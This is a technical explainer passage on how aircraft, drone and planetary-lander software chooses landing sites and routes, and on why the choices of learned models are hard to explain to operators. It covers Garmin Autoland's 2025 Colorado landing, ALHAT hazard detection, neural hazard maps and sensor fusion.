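# Explaining how learned systems choose landing sites and routes

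## Background: automated choices of where to land and which way to go

Aircraft, drones, spacecraft and rovers increasingly carry software that chooses a landing site or a route. Engineers wrote every rule by hand in some of these systems. Others partly use a learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data, so nobody can simply look up the rule behind a given choice. Explaining such a choice means telling the people responsible for the vehicle why the software picked one site or route over another, well enough that they can decide whether to accept it. The subject draws on machine learning, aircraft certification and human-factors research (the study of how people work with machines).

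### An emergency landing in Colorado

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air carrying two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when the cabin suddenly lost pressure at 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Two systems from the avionics company Garmin then engaged on their own: an emergency descent mode, and Autoland, which picks an airport, flies there, lands and brakes to a stop without a pilot's help. Autoland picked Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and the aircraft landed there safely. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the fullest press account. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), Garmin called it the first start-to-finish use of the system in a real emergency. It was still the only recorded one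 in October 2026, by which time more than 2,500 aircraft had the system (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*).

During the descent, a synthetic voice broadcast the aircraft's position, the airport, the runway (30 Right) and the time to landing, 19 minutes. It also gave the reason as "pilot incapacitation", which was wrong because both pilots were conscious. Their company, Buffalo River Aviation, said they deliberately left Autoland engaged because they were in cloud and icing over mountains, they did not know why the aircraft had lost pressure, and the system works all-or-nothing. They were ready to take back the controls. Ryan gives the same account in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*, but both reports rely on the company for what happened in the cockpit.

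The false reason came from Autoland's scripted broadcast. *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice to pilots from the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists three ways Autoland can activate: erratic flying with no response from the pilot, an emergency descent with no response, or a press of the button. Autoland broadcasts the same text in all three cases, including the words "pilot incapacitation". ABC News first reported an incapacitated pilot based on that audio and had to correct the story.

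The voice did not explain why it had picked that airport. A reader commenting under Ryan's article asked why it would carry a depressurised aircraft towards high mountains when lower ground and Grand Junction lay to the west. That reader's view of the terrain and weather is unchecked and may be mistaken, but the question is a good one. In its statement, the company said only that the airport was suitable "per Garmin criteria".

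Autoland's choice of runway can be explained, at least in principle, because people wrote the criteria down. *Emergency autoland system* (Haskins, Duerksen and colleagues, 2021), a patent owned by Garmin, describes a method. The software works out from the fuel on board which airports the aircraft can reach, and excludes those with no hard runway or no suitable satellite-guided approach. It then gives each remaining runway a merit $M$ between −1 and 1 for each of several attributes, such as length, width, weather, travel time and whether the airport has a control tower. A negative merit means that the attribute is outside its limits. Each attribute also has a predetermined weight $K$, and the runway's total is $\sum K M$. If any attribute is outside its limits, the software subtracts a penalty of $\sum K$. No runway can score more than $\sum K$ before the penalty, so a runway with an attribute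 outside its limits ends up below zero, and the software can choose it only if every other remaining runway also has an attribute outside its limits.

In an invented example, runway length has a weight of 3 and travel time a weight of 1. A runway with merits of 0.5 for length and 0.9 for travel time scores 2.4. Another runway has an ideal length (1.0) but is slightly too far away (−0.1). Its weighted sum is 2.9, but a penalty of 4 for the negative merit lowers its score to −1.1. Anyone with the weights and the flight data could repeat this calculation for Denver and Grand Junction and see which attribute made the difference.

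Before the system was certified, Garmin's engineers told the magazine Twin & Turbine that each aircraft manufacturer sets its own weights. Piper, for instance, wanted 5,000 feet of runway for its M600 but would accept 4,500 if there was nothing better. Test pilots reviewed the choices until their reaction was "Yeah, that's the decision I would make." In Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot*, the engineers say they began by asking how pilots make the decision. None of these accounts mentions training on data. All the evidence suggests that the rules for choosing a site were written by hand, but it does not prove this, because the certified code may differ from the patent.

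The OECD incident monitor's entry *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), however, classes the landing as an AI incident because the system "autonomously controls the aircraft". That phrase describes automation but doesn't establish whether any part of the system was learned, which is what matters for explanation.

### Terms

The most common kind of learned model is a neural network. *Deep Learning-based Spacecraft Relative Navigation Methods* (Song, Rondao and Aouf, 2021) defines one as a mapping $y = f(x, \theta)$, where $x$ is the input, such as a picture of the ground, $y$ is the output, such as the label "rock", and $\theta$ is the network's parameters. Training searches for the values of $\theta$ that best reproduce the correct labels on a set of examples. Autoland's weights are also numbers, but a person chose each one, and each applies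 to a named factor such as runway length. A network may have millions of parameters, and in general no single one represents anything a pilot would recognise.

The operator is the pilot, dispatcher, drone controller or mission planner who can accept, reject or override the system's choice. A hazard map is a grid laid over the terrain, with an estimate for each cell of how dangerous it would be to land or drive there. For example, *Jezero's Hazard Map* (2021), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, shows the hazards of a Martian crater in red and safer ground in blue and green. A candidate site is a landing place that the system has scored and could choose.

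An explanation is an account of why the system produced its output. It is faithful if it matches what determined the output, and plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, as in the Colorado broadcast, where "pilot incapacitation" was convincing enough to reach the news but the actual trigger, according to the company, was cabin pressure. Answering the question about Grand Junction requires a contrastive explanation, which accounts for the choice by comparing it with a named alternative.

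### Four settings

How useful an explanation can be depends heavily on the vehicle and who is in charge of it. Four situations cover most of the range.

| Setting | Who is responsible | Sensors and data | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| A planetary lander avoiding hazards | The mission team | Descent camera, motion sensors, stored hazard map | Seconds |
| A drone landing in an unprepared place | The drone controller and the company flying it | Camera, sometimes lidar or radar, stored maps, battery level | Seconds to a few minutes |
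| An airliner diverting to another airport | The captain, working with the airline's dispatcher | Runway data, weather, fuel, condition of the aircraft | Minutes, sometimes an hour or more |
| A rover's planned drive | Mission planners on Earth | Orbital images, the rover's own pictures, terrain models | Hours |

The Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in February 2021 is the model case for the lander. Much of the landing area in Jezero Crater was dangerous, with cliffs, rocks and dune fields that a rover could never have driven out of (*Mars 2020 Lander Vision System Flight Performance*). The mission team identified these hazards from orbital images before launch and stored a map of them on board. During the descent, one program estimated the spacecraft's position on the map and a second, Safe Target Selection, picked a landing point clear of the hazards (Johnson 2021, *Mars 2020 Lander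 Vision System*). The designers gave the vision system about 25 seconds, starting at about 13,000 feet. A radio signal takes minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so nobody could have intervened. The people responsible made all their decisions beforehand, when they drew the map and set the rule for using it.

A drone that loses power over a suburb has a harder problem in one respect, because no one has surveyed the area for landing. Autoland avoids this difficulty. According to the FAA, the certified system goes only to airports with a published satellite-guided approach, although the patent by Haskins and colleagues also lists fields and lakes as possible destinations. The drone has to find ground that is flat, clear and empty of people. It must rely largely on what its sensors detect at that moment, since a stored map will not show a parked van or a child on a lawn. The person controlling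 the drone is responsible for it but may have lost the radio link, in which case the drone must choose a site without human help, as a Mars lander does.

In an airliner, the operator is on board and trained, and usually has help on the ground. The candidate sites are known airports with good data, but *A fuzzy-based site selection framework for emergency landings of commercial aircraft* reports that most earlier methods rank sites by their own characteristics, such as runway length, approach quality and crosswind, and leave out the complete emergency trajectory. The complaint about the King Air likewise concerned the mountains on the way rather than the runway. Garmin's patent does take terrain and weather along the route into account, so the complaint may be about how much they count. Smoke in the cabin leaves the crew minutes, while a sick passenger over an ocean may leave them an hour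 to discuss the choice.

Of the four, a rover's drive leaves the most room for error. Planners study the terrain, lay out a series of waypoints, check them and send them to the rover. NASA has already tried this on Mars with waypoints planned by an AI model. If the planners dislike a route, they can reject it, which usually causes a delay. A rover can also stop and wait for instructions, which nothing in the air can do for long.

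### When there is time to read an explanation

The time a person has between learning of an automated choice and losing the chance to change it matters more than how fast the system computes it. Autoland picks its airport in 0.3 seconds according to Plane & Pilot, or in 0.8 seconds or less according to Twin & Turbine. Both are far too fast for a person to follow, but the King Air's crew still had many minutes in which to object.

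Autoland waits 25 seconds after its first distress call before it manoeuvres, so that controllers can move other traffic. A pilot can cancel it at any time with the autopilot disconnect button. The software may switch to another airport if the weather changes, but only until the aircraft reaches the final approach fix, where the last leg to the runway begins. A conscious pilot could easily read two lines in that time explaining why the system preferred Denver to Grand Junction.

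A lander acts on its choice of site before anyone has time to read an explanation. Engineers can study the hazard map and the selection rule for years before the landing to learn how the system chooses in general, but they can learn why it made a particular choice only afterwards, from the recorded data. A drone controller may have time for one word or a coloured overlay on the video, but is otherwise in the same position as the lander's engineers. An airline crew can use a short explanation during the decision. Rover planners can read a long one before the rover moves, with the rejected routes shown beside the chosen one.

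The reader must also be able to use the explanation. Autoland is designed for when the pilot is unconscious and the reader is a frightened passenger. Garmin tested its display on people who were not pilots, and it shows the aircraft's position, the destination, the arrival time and the fuel remaining. A passenger has no use for how the system scored the crosswind. A conscious pilot would want more detail, including what the system ignores. The FAA warns that Autoland does not check notices of closed runways, cannot see and avoid other traffic and will not change its route on a controller's instruction. An explanation could therefore faithfully list every factor in the score without indicating that the runway was closed.

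### Which systems are learned

As of late 2026, the part of the one certified system in the Colorado case that chooses an airport appears to be hand-written. Perseverance's onboard landing software also appears to be hand-written. It matched landmarks in the camera images against a stored map and picked a target from prepared data. Song and colleagues wrote in 2021 that doubts about the reliability of deep learning (neural networks with many layers) were keeping it out of use in the space industry, and that training images were scarce. Since then, a learned model has been used to plan rover drives, but on the ground, where people can check its output before the rover moves.

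The clearest examples of learned parts in aircraft come from test and research programmes. Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes one for an airliner test aircraft. Airbus pursued it because an aircraft that could find the runway by camera would not need an instrument landing system (radio beams that guide an aircraft down to the runway). Of the nearly 4,000 airports that Airbus aircraft use, fewer than 1,000 have such a system, and fewer than 100 have the most precise category. The FAA sponsored a year of research by Cruceru, van Dijk and colleagues at the Swiss company Daedalean into similar neural-network runway guidance. In both projects the network helps to guide the aircraft to a runway but does not choose the airport.

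Space and drone testing also overlap, so headlines about them are easy to misread. NASA's *Practicing for Safe Landings on the Moon and Beyond* (2026) shows a drone carrying the agency's guidance system for precise landings through a series of manoeuvres in August 2026. A remote pilot was flying the drone, so it was not choosing its own landing site. Drones in general choose landing sites in different ways. One may follow a stored list of safe places, another may rely on a trained camera model, and a third may use a network to label the ground and a hand-written rule to choose among the labels. "Learned" properly describes a part of such a system, so an operator who wants an explanation has to know which part determined the choice.

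## How a learned model gets from sensor data to a site or path

Most landing software chooses a site in stages. It gathers camera images, lidar ranges (distances measured with laser pulses) and stored maps, and aligns them so that they refer to the same ground. It then labels each pixel or terrain cell as safe or dangerous to make a hazard map. Safe patches big enough for the vehicle become candidate sites, and the software scores each one and picks the one with the highest score. A learned model can do any of these jobs, but in many published systems it does only the labelling. Several of the learned systems borrow their stages, and even their definition of "safe", from NASA's hand-written version, so this section starts there.

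### ALHAT, the hand-written predecessor

NASA's Autonomous Landing Hazard Avoidance Technology (ALHAT) project dates from about 2006. During the descent, an onboard lidar builds a digital elevation map, a grid that records the height of the ground in each cell. *Optimization of Lidar Based Landing Hazard Detection* (Johnson, Vaughan and colleagues, 2022) describes how the software processes this map. The software looks for holes, where the lidar got no return or a rock blocked the beam, and fills them temporarily so that later calculations have no gaps. It then places a model of the lander at each cell, with the footpads resting on the terrain, and calculates the tilt. Since the lander might touch down facing any direction, the software repeats this for a range of orientations. It also runs a roughness check, which calculates the probability that something under the lander's body sticks up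 far enough to do damage, allowing for errors in the lidar heights.

Iiyama, Tomita and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Landing Site Selection*, give pseudocode for combining the two checks. The safety value $V$ of a cell is

$$V = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \max_o S_o > \bar{S} \\ \min_o P_o & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $S_o$ is the slope with the lander in orientation $o$, $\bar{S}$ is the steepest slope the lander can tolerate, and $P_o$ is the probability that the ground is smooth enough. A cell is therefore only as good as its worst orientation. The software then marks the holes as hazards again and blurs the whole map, because the lander won't come down exactly where it aims and a safe cell surrounded by boulders is a poor target. The peaks of the blurred map are the candidate sites.

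This is slow because the work grows as $N^2M^3$ for a map $N$ cells wide and a lander $M$ cells wide. The software has $N^2$ places to try, a number of orientations that grows with $M$, and about $M^2$ cells to check under the lander each time. When Johnson and colleagues timed it on a small ARM processor, one map took 11,600 seconds (more than three hours) with 10 cm steps, 4.8 seconds with 50 cm steps, and 0.2 seconds with 110 cm steps. They coarsened the map by keeping the highest point in each block of cells, so the software may reject good ground but shouldn't overlook a boulder. On a synthetic copy of the Apollo 12 terrain, the three safest sites stayed in the same part of the map as the steps grew, though Johnson and colleagues say the method needs more detailed analysis.

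*Flight Testing ALHAT Precision Landing Technologies Integrated Onboard the Morpheus Rocket Vehicle* reports that NASA demonstrated ALHAT in 2014 on a small rocket-powered test lander. In one landing on a mock lunar surface, ALHAT chose a spot 1.4 metres east of the centre of the landing pad, according to *NASA's Morpheus Lander Prototype Touches Down on Mock Moonscape (Video)*. As with Autoland's choice of runway, an engineer with the recorded data could redo the calculation and see why ALHAT chose that spot over the centre of the pad.

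Johnson and colleagues note that China has already used onboard hazard detection in landings on the Moon and Mars, although its landers had to hover while a fairly slow lidar scanned the ground. NASA's follow-up project is SPLICE, for which Restrepo, Chen and colleagues describe a new lidar and new detection algorithms.

### From aligned images to a winning site

Software that combines a camera image with a stored map has to work out which part of the map the image shows. If it picks the wrong part, the lander can end up in a crater even if the hazard map describes the terrain accurately.

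Shadows are the main difficulty on the Moon. When Perseverance landed on Mars, the late-afternoon light was close to that of its reference images, which helped. In *Learning Illumination Invariant Features for Lunar South Pole with Deep Learning*, Georgakis and Ansar tested image matching for the lunar south pole, where the Sun is always low and the shadows are long. A classical method that compares distinctive points in two images began to fail when the Sun's direction differed by 60 degrees. A neural network trained on ordinary outdoor photographs performed poorly beyond 90 degrees. After further training on about 25,000 pairs of artificial lunar images, the network found 479 matches between two images with the Sun on opposite sides and 3 degrees apart in height. Of these matches, 41.8% were accurate to within a pixel (10 metres on the ground). A later step would have to discard the worst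 matches.

Lunghi and colleagues built an early learned system for lunar landing, described in a survey by Song and colleagues, that covers the remaining stages. Hand-written code calculates 13 numbers for each pixel of a camera image. Twelve describe brightness and how it varies nearby, at three scales, and the last is the angle of the Sun. A neural network with only 15 nodes turns these numbers into hazard values, which form a map of 256 by 256 pixels. Hand-written code then applies a threshold to the map to find candidate sites, and scores each one by its size, its distance from the planned landing point and the hazard values inside it. The lander aims for the site with the highest score.

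Lunghi and colleagues tested the system on only eight images (four landscapes, each under two Sun angles), which is far too few to estimate how often it would pick a bad site. Most later networks take the raw image or elevation map as input instead of the 13 hand-made numbers. Some systems turn the labels into a symbolic scene graph, a list of objects and their relationships, instead of a hazard map.

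Choosing a route differs only at the end of the process. The software converts the danger in each cell to a cost $c_i$ and searches for the path with the lowest total, $\sum c_i$. A rover may therefore take a long detour even though every cell on the direct line is passable, because many small costs along that line add up to slightly more than the detour's total. An explanation has to compare the whole route with another whole route, since a single cell may not be responsible for the choice.

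### Combining sensors

Sensor fusion can happen at different points in this process. In early fusion, the software joins the raw data before any model interprets it, for example by stacking camera brightness and lidar height as two layers of one input. In intermediate fusion, the software first extracts features from each sensor's data, such as slope from lidar and craters from the camera, and a model then evaluates all the features together. In late fusion, the software assesses safety from each sensor's data separately, then combines the assessments.

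Serrano, Bajracharya and colleagues (2006), in *A Novel Tiered Sensor Fusion Approach for Terrain Characterization*, designed a Mars lander's software that contains examples of both later kinds. Between 10 and 8 km above the ground only the radar is in range. The camera joins it below 8 km and the lidar below 1 km. One of their methods corresponds to intermediate fusion. It takes features $f_1, \dots, f_N$ from all the working sensors and calculates the probability that the terrain is safe:

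$$P(S \mid f_1, \dots, f_N) = \frac{P(S)\prod_i P(f_i \mid S)}{P(f_1, \dots, f_N)}$$

This assumes that slope and roughness are independent among safe places, and also among unsafe ones. The model learns the probabilities on the right from example terrains whose safety is known, but it is small, and every number in it belongs to a named feature.

Another of their methods corresponds to late fusion. Hand-written rules produce a separate safety map for the radar, the camera and the lidar, and the software averages the maps, weighting each by how far it can rely on that sensor at that moment:

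$$s = \frac{\beta_r s_r + \beta_c s_c + \beta_l s_l}{\beta_r + \beta_c + \beta_l}$$

Here $s_r$, $s_c$ and $s_l$ are the radar, camera and lidar safety scores for a cell, from 0 to 1, and the $\beta$ values are the certainties. When the Sun is low, the camera might get a certainty of only 0.2 and the lidar 0.8. If the camera score is 0.9, the lidar score is 0.3 and the radar is off, the fused score is 0.42. The separate scores remain available, so a reviewer can see that the sensors disagreed and which one influenced the fused score more.

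Early fusion leaves no such record, but it lets a model use combinations of raw data that late fusion discards. A dark patch in a camera image might be a shadow or a hole, and the model can tell which from the lidar height at the same spot. In late fusion, the camera rules may already have marked a shadow as dangerous, and the average only partly corrects the mistake. Neither method is always safer, but late fusion is easier to explain, so an organisation that wants explanations may accept some loss of accuracy to use it.

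Even readable rules can be misread. Serrano and colleagues' radar rules mark very high and very low ground as highly unsafe, including flat ground on a crater floor, because a rover that landed there couldn't drive far. An operator who saw the red cells might wrongly assume they marked rocks or slopes.

Planners on Earth can use more data than a lander has. In *Optimized Landing Site Selection at the Lunar South Pole*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) used a neural network to assess possible sites by scientific and engineering criteria, including visibility, topography and the distribution of volatiles (substances such as water ice that evaporate easily). The sites it identified cover less than 1% of the area.

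### A network that labels the ground

Moghe and Zanetti (2020), in *A Deep learning approach to Hazard detection for Autonomous Lunar landing*, trained a network to produce the hazard map directly from elevation data. They cut square maps, 400 cells on a side, from data collected by NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. They labelled the hazards in these maps with a rule that calculates the slope at each cell from the neighbouring heights, marks slopes above 5 degrees as hazardous, removes small specks and widens the remaining hazards to leave a margin. They then trained the network to reproduce these labels from the heights alone, with and without added noise.

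Moghe and Zanetti argue that training a network to imitate an existing rule is useful because a more complicated rule would take longer to run on a lander, whereas the network takes the same time however complicated the rule used to label its training data. Their network took 67 milliseconds per map, though on a desktop graphics card rather than a spacecraft computer.

They tested it on 100 maps from a different region of the Moon, 16 million cells in all, and it labelled about 92% of them correctly. For a lander, the two kinds of error matter very differently: labelling safe ground as hazardous wastes a site, while labelling a hazard as safe may destroy the vehicle. So they also trained versions with a heavier penalty for false safes. Leaving out a scaling factor and a smoothing term, each version minimised

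$$L = 1 - \frac{TS}{TS + K \cdot FS + FH}$$

where $TS$ is the number of safe cells labelled safe, $FS$ the number of hazardous cells labelled safe, $FH$ the number of safe cells labelled hazardous, and $K$ the weight on the dangerous error.

| Weight $K$ | Hazardous cells labelled safe | Safe cells labelled hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.7% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 35 | 2.9% | 16.8% |
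| 65 | 1.0% | 28.0% |

Getting the dangerous error down to 1% meant giving up more than a quarter of the safe ground. Raising $K$ further, to 75, didn't help. Most of the errors lay along the borders between safe and hazardous areas. The network doesn't pick a site itself, but Moghe and Zanetti strongly recommend landing well away from a border.

The network's output is hard to use as a measure of confidence, at least in the version without the extra penalty. The network gives each cell a number between 0 and 1, which looks like a probability of safety. Hazardous cells that it wrongly labelled safe averaged 0.985, while safe cells that it labelled correctly averaged 0.999. A stricter threshold would therefore catch few of the mistakes unless it was extremely close to 1.

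There is also some doubt about what the 92% refers to. Moghe and Zanetti's specification rules out surface features larger than 20 cm. But Iiyama and colleagues rejected the same orbiter's terrain models as a substitute for lidar because each cell was about 50 metres across, and generated artificial terrain instead. If Moghe and Zanetti's maps were nearly that coarse, they showed no individual rocks, and the network could only have learned about larger features such as hillsides. *Real-Time Stochastic Terrain Mapping and Processing for Autonomous Safe Landing* (2024) makes a related criticism of deep-learning methods for lidar data, which it says typically judge slope and ignore roughness.

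### Averaging repeated passes

One way to get a better measure of confidence is to run the network several times with small random changes and see whether the answers agree. Engineers commonly do this by switching off a random selection of the network's nodes on each run, a technique called dropout. Because the result approximates averaging over many networks that would all fit the training data, the approach goes by the name of Bayesian deep learning. Writing $f(x, \theta_m)$ for the network's output on the $m$-th run, with input $x$ and randomly altered parameters $\theta_m$, the estimated probability that a cell is safe is

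$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} f(x, \theta_m)$$

and the uncertainty is the entropy of that average,

$$H = -\hat{p}\log_2 \hat{p} - (1-\hat{p})\log_2(1-\hat{p}),$$

which is 0 when $\hat{p}$ is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when $\hat{p}$ is 0.5.

*Bayesian Deep Learning for Segmentation for Autonomous Safe Planetary Landing* (2021) applies this to elevation maps, with $M = 8$. (Segmentation means labelling every pixel.) The system produces a safety map and an uncertainty map, and excludes from the search any cell whose uncertainty is above a threshold. It is meant to deal with sensor noise, which degrades conventional methods such as ALHAT's. The experiments use simulated Martian terrain and the researchers' own replica of ALHAT, so they don't show how the network would compare with NASA's code or perform with a real lidar.

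In a hypothetical case, six of the eight runs give a cell 0.98 and two give it 0.10. The average is 0.76 and the entropy is about 0.80, so the software would probably exclude the cell. A single run would have had a three in four chance of returning 0.98, with no sign of a problem.

However, if all eight runs return 0.985 for a hazardous cell, the entropy is only about 0.11 and the cell passes. Repeated runs reveal an error only when their outputs differ, and networks trained on the same data with the same gaps may well make the same mistake. The entropy is also the same whether every run returns 0.5 or half return 0 and half return 1. The first case suggests ambiguous ground, while the second suggests that the training data didn't determine the answer, which more data might fix. An uncertainty map shows where the network's predictions are uncertain, but not why.

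### Three sites and a narrow win

A small invented example shows how the stages fit together. A drone has to land and has found three candidate sites. A neural network estimates the clearance $s$ of each site, meaning how free it is of obstacles, from the camera image. Hand-written code calculates the flatness $f$ from lidar. The distance $d$ comes from the navigation system. All three run from 0 to 1, and the software calculates

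$$\text{score} = s \times f - 0.2d$$

| Site | Clearance $s$ (camera) | Flatness $f$ (lidar) | Distance $d$ | $s \times f$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.5 | 0.720 | 0.620 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.665 | **0.645** |
| C | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.435 |

The drone goes to B. The method is late fusion because the camera and the lidar each produce a number before the formula combines them. The formula multiplies the two numbers, so a lack of obstacles can't make up for bumpy ground, and C comes last despite having the best clearance. A has the highest product but loses to B because it is farther away.

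B wins by only 0.025. If the network's clearance value for B is too high by 0.05, a modest error for a camera model, B should have scored 0.5975 and A should have won. The ranking alone doesn't show that such an error could change the winner, but repeated passes might. If they gave B clearances ranging from 0.65 to 0.75, some of them would rank A first, and the system could report a near tie.

The arithmetic shows why B beat A, but not why B's clearance is 0.70, because that number came out of the network.

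### Uncertain ground

Much of the work since 2023 deals with uncertainty about the terrain itself, which remains even if the labelling is perfect. *Stochastic Hazard Detection For Landing Under Topographic Uncertainty* (2023) starts from an elevation map in which each height is a probability distribution instead of a fixed number. For every point, it calculates one probability that the slope is safe and another that the roughness is safe. An operator could then learn that a site was rejected for its roughness, and by how much it fell short.

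*A Stochastic Approach to Terrain Maps for Safe Lunar Landing* (2025) builds terrain maps of the Moon's shadowed south pole from orbiter data. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates the height between measured points and gives each estimate a margin of error, which grows with distance from the nearest measurement. The Gaussian process counts as a learned model because its settings come from data, but unlike a typical neural network, it directly shows where its estimates are based on little data.

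Uncertainty also changes during the descent. In *Risk-Averse Lander Site Selection under Altitude-Limited Information* (2026), the lander starts with a coarse map, and finer details such as rocks appear only as it gets lower. Its sensors add nothing to the stored map until it drops below a certain altitude, after which new measurements count for more and more. The uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge rather than randomness in the terrain, so a closer look removes it. Such a lander can choose one site at 800 metres and another at 200 without having malfunctioned, so an explanation of its choice has to include when the lander made it and what data it had.

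*HALO* (2023) plans for such changes of landing site. Its software, which ran on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four propellers), finds several sites, plans paths towards all of them together, and keeps checking whether each is still usable as measurements arrive. The vehicle may fly for a while in a direction that suits several sites, and during that time there is no chosen site to explain.

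### Policies that skip the score

All these systems contain a map or a list of scores that a person can look at. A learned policy may have neither, because it chooses an action directly from the current situation. NASA's research project summary *Real-Time Terrain Mapping and Processing for Safe Landing via Deep Neural Networks* proposes both approaches. A network can learn to evaluate landing zones from labelled terrain, or it can use reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) to learn when and where to divert during a descent.

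A policy can also learn by imitation. Song and colleagues describe a network that Furfaro and colleagues trained this way. Furfaro's team calculated a set of fuel-saving descents to the Moon and rendered the images a camera would have taken along the way. They trained the network to produce the right control actions from three successive images, then retrained it on the cases it had handled badly. Because the example descents were chosen to save fuel, the network steers a landing rather than comparing sites. Such a system leaves little to inspect, because its input is images and its output is control commands.

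Iiyama and colleagues used reinforcement learning for the choice of site. Every five seconds, their policy receives 44 numbers: the lander's position, velocity and mass, its current target, the width of the area in view, and a safety map that another network has compressed to 32 numbers. It returns five. Two of them move the target. The other three adjust a standard guidance formula,

$$a = \frac{K_R}{t^2}\,\mathrm{ZEM} - \frac{K_V}{t}\,\mathrm{ZEV},$$

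where $a$ is the acceleration to apply, $t$ is the time left, and ZEM and ZEV are how far off the lander's final position and velocity would be if the engine did nothing more. The policy sets $K_R$ and $K_V$ and adjusts $t$. In training, it earned a reward for ending on safe ground and penalties for crashing or running out of fuel, among other things.

In 1,000 simulated descents, each towards a target where at least 80% of the surrounding ground was hazardous, the policy landed safely 94.8% of the time. A rule that chose the safest cell in view once, at 500 metres, landed safely 89.7% of the time. When Iiyama and colleagues kept the learned choice of target but fixed the guidance settings, the figure was 93.2%, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing the target better or more often. With 1,000 descents each, the remaining gap of 1.6 points could be chance. They didn't test a rule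 that picks the safest cell again every five seconds, so it is hard to say how much the learning contributed. The simulation also gave the policy its exact position.

This policy still relies on hand-written judgements of safety. Its map comes from ALHAT's slope and roughness rules, with noise added. Iiyama and colleagues tried and failed to train a policy on raw elevation data instead. The policy does not give each site a score. In one simulated descent it braked hard early, which the researchers explain as a way to stay high and keep a wide area in view. That explanation is sensible, but they inferred it from the trajectory, and none of the policy's five output numbers describes the view.

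During training, a second network, the critic, does produce something like a score. It estimates the total reward to expect after a given action, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates. After a flight, engineers could use the critic to compare the target the policy chose with one it didn't choose. But the policy doesn't use the critic when it picks a target, and the critic's estimates can be wrong, so a higher estimate for the chosen target wouldn't establish why the policy chose it.

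## Why the model's reasons are hard to report

Engineers who have a neural network's files can read every parameter and record every number it computes during a flight. But they usually can't turn those numbers into a statement that is true of the network, short enough to read, and useful to the operator who has to accept or reject the network's choice. Five problems make this difficult, and a method that addresses one may not help with the others.

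### Features without names

A network that scores landing sites converts each image into hundreds or thousands of intermediate numbers, and training determines what each one responds to. Suppose one of these numbers is high for mown lawns, gravel drives and corrugated roofs, which share a fine, regular texture, and that a high value raises the site's score. There is no everyday word for what these surfaces have in common. If the display labelled the number "lawn", the label would be wrong over a roof. "Fine, regular texture" would be accurate, but a drone controller who read it still wouldn't know whether the surface could bear the drone's weight.

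Hand-made features avoid part of this problem. Lunghi and colleagues' lunar system used 13 numbers, each with a definition, though few pilots would describe a boulder field by how its brightness varies at three scales. Iiyama and colleagues' policy received its safety map as 32 numbers from another network, and training did not require any of them to mean "rocks to the north". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on language software, point out that researchers have no data on which models or decisions correspond to concepts that people can read. Any translation into words may therefore introduce errors that nobody has measured.

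The model's reasons are hard to report even to a more expert reader. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) groups pilots with technically skilled users who need detailed, field-specific information. But a pilot's technical vocabulary covers concepts like crosswind and braking distance, and an image network may use neither.

### Credit shared between sensors

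In another invented case, the shadow of a block of flats falls across level grass. The shadow looks like a hole in the camera image, but the lidar heights are accurate. A network that takes both as a single input gives the site a safety score of 0.8. Engineers replace each sensor's data in turn with a typical reading and run the network again to find out what that sensor contributed.

| Data given to the network | Safety score |
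|---|---|
| Typical camera, typical lidar | 0.5 |
| Real camera, typical lidar | 0.2 |
| Typical camera, real lidar | 0.9 |
| Real camera, real lidar | 0.8 |

The real camera image lowers the score by 0.3 when combined with typical lidar data, but by only 0.1 when combined with the real lidar data, because the network has learned to give less weight to a dark patch on level ground. Both figures are correct, so any single figure for the camera depends on a convention for dividing the sensors' joint effect between them. Jacovi and Goldberg note that heat maps, which colour each part of an input by its importance, assume that the parts contribute independently, which is not true here.

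Sensors that agree cause a different problem. Boulders may show up in both the camera and the lidar data, and the network may reject a site when either shows them. If engineers then remove only the camera data or only the lidar data, the network will still reject the site. This test makes it look as if neither sensor mattered, although together they determined the result.

When the camera and lidar almost always agree during training, it is also hard to tell which one a network depends on. If nearly every dark patch in the training data was a real hole, a network that relied on the camera and one that relied on the lidar could do equally well in tests. They would behave differently when a shadow fell on good ground, which is when an operator most needs to know which sensor the network relies on.

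### Why B, and why B over A

Choosing a site means comparing it with others, so the winner's score only partly explains the choice. A contrastive explanation adds a comparison between the winner and a named alternative. In the previous section's three-site example, each score was clearance times flatness, minus 0.2 times distance, and the winner, B, had a flatness of 0.95. A controller who asked only about B would probably hear that it was very flat and close by. Comparing B with the other sites gives a more useful answer.

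| Comparison | Difference from clearance × flatness | Difference from distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −0.055 | +0.080 | +0.025 |
| B over C | +0.190 | +0.020 | +0.210 |

B beat C mainly because it was flatter. It beat A, which had better ground, only because it was closer. If the drone had plenty of battery left, a controller might well override it and send it to A, but would have no reason to do so if told only about B's flatness. By the same arithmetic, A would have won if its distance had been below 0.375 instead of 0.5.

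The controller may also ask about a place that was never scored. If the software excluded a nearby football pitch at the hazard-map stage, there are no scores to compare, and the answer has to be the rule or label that excluded it. Similarly, the reader who asked why the King Air didn't go to Grand Junction couldn't tell from an explanation of the chosen airport alone whether Autoland had ruled Grand Junction out or given it a lower total.

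### Reasons that lie in the future

A policy learned by trial and reward chooses actions for their consequences. The standard measure of those consequences is $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the total reward expected from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and then following the policy $\pi$ (Saulières, 2026, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*).

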